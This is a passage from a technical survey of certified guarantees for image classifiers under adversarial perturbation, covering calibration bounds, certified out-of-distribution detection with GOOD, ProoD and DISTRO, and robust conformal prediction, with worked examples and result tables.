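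CalCErt therefore predicts how bad calibration will get. Fillioux and colleagues tested it on 11 medical tasks, from blood cells to retinal scans, with attacks of length 0.1. When the test data resembled the calibration data, 90 to 99% of the bins stayed within CalCErt's limit. Limits based on the calibration error measured on noisy or attacked images held for fewer than half the bins. However, for the two smaller of three Vision Transformers, CalCErt's limit differed from the measured gap by 0.32 to 0.50 on average, so it was often far too cautious. With a ResNet-18 on data from a different source, only 23 to 57% of the bins stayed within the limit.

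These tests used random noise and attacks aimed at the label, such as FGSM and PGD. An attack that looked for places where confidence suddenly steepens would be a harder test. Fillioux and colleagues call the work an exploratory first step, but ordinary attacks have already exceeded the limit, so "certified" is too strong a word for it.

### Ceilings on confidence for unfamiliar images

When an image is unfamiliar, an attacker wants the classifier to accept it, so a useful certificate is an upper limit on the classifier's confidence. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) obtained such a limit with interval bound propagation.

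This method calculates the range of each value in the network, layer by layer. Suppose two pixels have values 0.5 and 0.2, an attacker can change each by 0.1, and a unit computes twice the first minus three times the second. Its lowest possible value is 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.1, and its highest is 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9. After the ReLU, the range is 0 to 0.9, which becomes an input range for the next layer. The last layer gives the largest possible lead of each class over each of the others. If no class can lead any other by more than 0.5, the confidence in a ten-class network is at most

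$$\frac{1}{1 + 9e^{-0.5}} = 0.155.$$

The ranges always contain the true values but are often too wide, because the method treats the values in a layer as independent. If two units both copy the same pixel, their difference is always zero, but the method gives it a range of −0.2 to 0.2. In an ordinary deep network, these errors grow until the limit on confidence is useless. GOOD, the training method of Bitterwolf and colleagues, therefore trains the network to lower this limit on a large collection of outlier images. On CIFAR-10, some outliers showed objects from the familiar classes, so one version lowered the limit only for the easiest 80% of outliers in each batch.

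The guaranteed AUROC in the table is calculated from the confidence on unaltered familiar images and, for each unfamiliar image, the highest confidence that the proof can't rule out. No attack on the unfamiliar images within the budget can push the AUROC below this figure. The budget is the most an attack can change each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Familiar images | Budget | Accuracy | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, no attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
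|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3 | 98.7% | Clothing | 100.0% | 78.0% |
| Digits | 0.3 | 98.7% | Letters | 99.0% | 3.3% |
| House numbers | 0.03 | 96.3% | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% of outliers | 0.01 | 90.1% | CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 42.3% |
| CIFAR-10, all outliers | 0.01 | 90.1% | CIFAR-100 | 70.0% | 54.2% |

The result for house numbers is close to perfect. On CIFAR-10, the better guarantee came with much worse detection when there was no attack. A guarantee below 50% doesn't mean that detection would be worse than guessing. For letters, the guaranteed AUROC is 3.3%, but the best attack tried left it at 53.8%, so the worst-case AUROC is between those two values.

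GOOD works only with fairly shallow networks, which limits their accuracy. Meinke and colleagues removed this limit with ProoD, which combines two networks. A small one estimates the probability $r(x)$ that an image is familiar, and an ordinary classifier of any size estimates the probability $c_k(x)$ of each class. The system outputs

$$p_k(x) = r(x)\,c_k(x) + \frac{1 - r(x)}{K}.$$

Since $c_k(x)$ can't exceed 1, a limit on $r(x)$ also limits the confidence. If interval propagation shows that $r(x)$ stays below 0.2 around an unfamiliar image, the confidence with ten classes can't exceed 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28, even if an attacker controls the ordinary classifier.

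This design also removes the overconfidence that ReLU networks have far from the data. The last layer of the small network has only negative weights, and its input features are nonnegative. So as the features grow along a ray, $r(x)$ falls to zero and every class probability approaches $1/K$.

With a budget of 0.01, ProoD had the following AUROCs:

| Familiar images | Accuracy | Unfamiliar images | No attack | Strongest attack tried | Guaranteed |
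|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | House numbers | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | House numbers | 91.5% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| ImageNet animals | 97.3% | Flowers | 96.9% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| ImageNet animals | 97.3% | Aircraft | 99.8% | 67.9% | 67.4% |

ProoD was about as accurate as an ordinary network. In each of these rows, the strongest attack brought its AUROC within a point of the guaranteed value, so better attacks or tighter proofs could change little for these networks. But an AUROC of 54% is barely better than guessing. Meinke and colleagues also report that no current method can prove a useful limit on the share of attacked unfamiliar images that are accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. The guarantee doesn't cover familiar images, so an attacker can still change their predicted labels or get them rejected.

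Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, used smoothing instead of intervals to limit confidence, so their bound applies to any classifier. If the smoothed confidence is $p > 1/2$, it can't exceed

$$p + \sqrt{2/\pi}\;\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

for any change within the certified radius. This formula is correct but weak. At $p = 0.55$ the limit is 0.65, and once $p$ passes about 0.66 the limit is above 1, which no probability can exceed anyway.

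DISTRO adds to ProoD a diffusion model trained to remove noise from images. It cleans each image in a single step before the image reaches the ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC under a PGD-based attack with a budget of 0.01 from 64.2% to 83.2%. The guarantee from interval propagation stayed at about 59.5%, because it comes from the small network that DISTRO reuses from ProoD.

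Franco and colleagues also report a "guaranteed" AUROC of 89.0% from smoothing, compared with 52.4% for ProoD, but it isn't a guarantee in the same sense. They gave a score of zero to every image whose smoothed confidence was 0.5 or less, although an attacker could raise it. With their noise level of 0.12, the formula for averages allows a confidence of 0.49 to rise to 0.83 after a change of length 0.12. They also scored familiar images by their upper limits, which helps the detector. The true worst-case AUROC could be much lower than 89%.

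### Sets of labels instead of confidences

Conformal prediction gives up on making a single confidence accurate. It returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 80%, however badly calibrated the network is. The split version, which Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, use, works as follows:

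1. Set aside $n$ labelled examples that the network didn't train on.
2. Give each one a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to its true label.
3. For a target of $1-\alpha$, let $Q$ be the score at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, when the scores are in ascending order.
4. For a new input, return every label with a probability of at least $1-Q$.

Suppose ten examples have scores 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85, and the target is 80%. The position is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9, so $Q$ is the ninth score, 0.60. Each set then contains every label with a probability of at least 0.40. If the network gives a new image 0.55 for "cat", 0.41 for "dog" and 0.04 for "fox", the set is {cat, dog}. If it gives "cat" 0.95, the set is {cat}.

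The guarantee assumes only that the ten examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the ranking. Ignoring ties, it is no higher than $Q$ if it takes one of the first nine places, which has a probability of 9/11, or about 82%. The guarantee still holds for a poor network, but the sets will be larger. A target of 95% would require an eleventh score, but there are only ten, so the set would have to contain every label.

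The 80% coverage is an average over inputs and calibration sets, so coverage could be 95% for cats and 65% for foxes if the two were equally common.

### How an attack empties the guarantee, and how to restore it

An attack breaks exchangeability because the calibration scores come from clean images and the new score doesn't. Suppose an attacker can raise the true label's score by 0.25. The score then stays within $Q$ only if it was at most 0.35 before the attack, as it was for seven of the ten calibration examples. Coverage falls from about 80% to about 70%. If the attacker can raise scores by 0.5, coverage falls to about 40%.

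If the attacker's largest possible effect is known, adding it to $Q$ repairs the rule. In the first case $Q$ becomes 0.85, and the sets include every label with a probability of at least 0.15. If an attack changes the probabilities of the first image to 0.30 for "cat", 0.60 for "dog" and 0.10 for "fox", the original rule returns {dog}, which is wrong, while the repaired rule returns {cat, dog}. However, clean images also get larger sets.

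Smoothing can provably limit an attacker's effect. According to Qian and Xing, Gendler and colleagues showed in 2022 that ordinary conformal sets lose their coverage under attacks of limited Euclidean length. They restored it by combining smoothed scores with a more conservative threshold. Under the bound for averages, with noise of 0.5 and an attack budget of 0.25, an attacker could raise a score of 0.60 to at most 0.77. The sets would then have to include every label with an average probability of at least 0.23 instead of 0.40.

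Later work has mostly tried to make the prediction sets smaller or reduce the computation required. Yan and colleagues (2024) made the sets considerably smaller by transforming the scores and changing the training. Scholten and Günnemann (2025) split the training data among several models and combined their predictions, which also protects against tampering with that data. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) introduced BinCP, which works on both ordinary images and binary data, where the noise is random bit flips.

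*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) introduces RCP1, a method that needs only one noisy copy of each input. It applies the smoothing bound to the coverage instead of to each score. Calibration and new images remain exchangeable when random noise is added once to each, so the usual guarantee holds on average over the noise. With noise of level $\sigma$, an attack of length $R$ can then lower coverage from $q$ to no less than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(q) - R/\sigma)$. To keep 90% coverage under an attack of length 0.25 with $\sigma = 0.5$, it is enough to aim for 96.3% without an attack.

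In the paper's tests with a ResNet on CIFAR-10, ordinary conformal sets lost their coverage under PGD, while the robust sets of both BinCP and RCP1 kept the target coverage. The attack on the smoothed method was a version of PGD adapted to smoothed scores, so the comparison didn't rely on an attack that the noise had made ineffective.

Qian and Xing attacked the calibration images as well. If the attack on the calibration images is the same as the one on the new images, all the scores are exchangeable and the guarantee holds again. If the new attack is somewhat stronger or weaker, coverage misses the target by an amount that grows with the difference. In tests on four image collections, with calibration budgets of 8/255 and 16/255 and a target of 90%, coverage stayed between 88% and 92% over a range of attack strengths. Adversarially trained networks produced much smaller prediction sets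 than ordinary ones.

Qian and Xing obtained these results using only one attack, FGSM, in training, calibration and testing. A stronger attack within the same budget could raise the scores further and lower the coverage, so their method predicts coverage under a known attack but doesn't certify it. They also report that Gendler and colleagues' method lost its coverage on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. This doesn't necessarily contradict that method's guarantee, which applies only to changes up to a stated Euclidean length. A change of 8/255 per colour value can exceed that length.

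### Trading certainty for speed

Conformal methods can also reduce the computation needed for ordinary certificates. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the full smoothing certificate with a quick check, such as whether the confidence on one noisy copy of an image passes a threshold. They run the full certificate only on a small set of unlabelled calibration images, and choose a threshold at which images rarely pass the quick check but fail the full certificate.

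Their guarantee is that an attacker can make the system approve a changed label on at most 5% of inputs, averaged over future inputs. An ordinary smoothing certificate covers each approved input separately, apart from a small chance of sampling error. The table gives their results for a ResNet on ImageNet with a budget of 0.14:

| Method | Images approved | Network runs for the certificate | Runs including the label |
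|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 70.1% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| Quick check only | 56.1% | 1 | 51 |
| Quick check, then smoothing if it rejects | 72.4% | 779 | 829 |

The 5% is a share of all inputs. Out of 1,000 images, the quick check approves 561, and the guarantee allows up to 50 of these, or 9%, to have changed labels. The measured rate was lower, at 2.3% of all inputs. The allowed perturbation is also tiny. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 photograph, a perturbation of length 0.14 changes each colour value by less than a tenth of one step out of 255.

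### What each guarantee covers

Each of these guarantees can hold while something else that a user cares about goes wrong:

| Guarantee | Covers | Can hold even if |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed label | One input | The label is wrong |
| Bounds on smoothed confidence | One input | The confidence is badly calibrated |
| Certified Brier score | The average over a labelled test set | One confident mistake does great harm |
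| GOOD and ProoD | The confidence on one unfamiliar input | An attack changes the label of a familiar input |
| Robust conformal sets | The average chance that the set contains the right label | The sets are too large to be useful |
| Quick check | The average rate of approved label changes | All the changes affect one class |

The approximate bound on ECE and CalCErt aren't in the table because neither is a proof.

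The certified Brier score is the only proven guarantee here about how well confidence matches the truth under attack. It applies to the images in the test set, but a standard sampling bound can extend it to new images from the same source. With 500 certified predictions, adding 0.055 to the score gives an upper limit on the average for new images that holds with about 95% probability, ignoring errors in the smoothing estimates. This limit, like the Brier score, combines calibration with refinement.

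A guarantee about the average is reasonable if an attacker alters images that other people submit, but an attacker who submits their own images can choose which ones to use. The conformal guarantees allow any change within the budget, but they require the original images to be exchangeable with the calibration set. A fraudster who tries 100 photographs and submits the one that the system gets wrong breaks that assumption without altering any pixels. Certificates for individual inputs still hold in this case because they don't depend on how the input was chosen. However, they cover only the label or confidence that the classifier gave the original photograph, which may already have been wrong.
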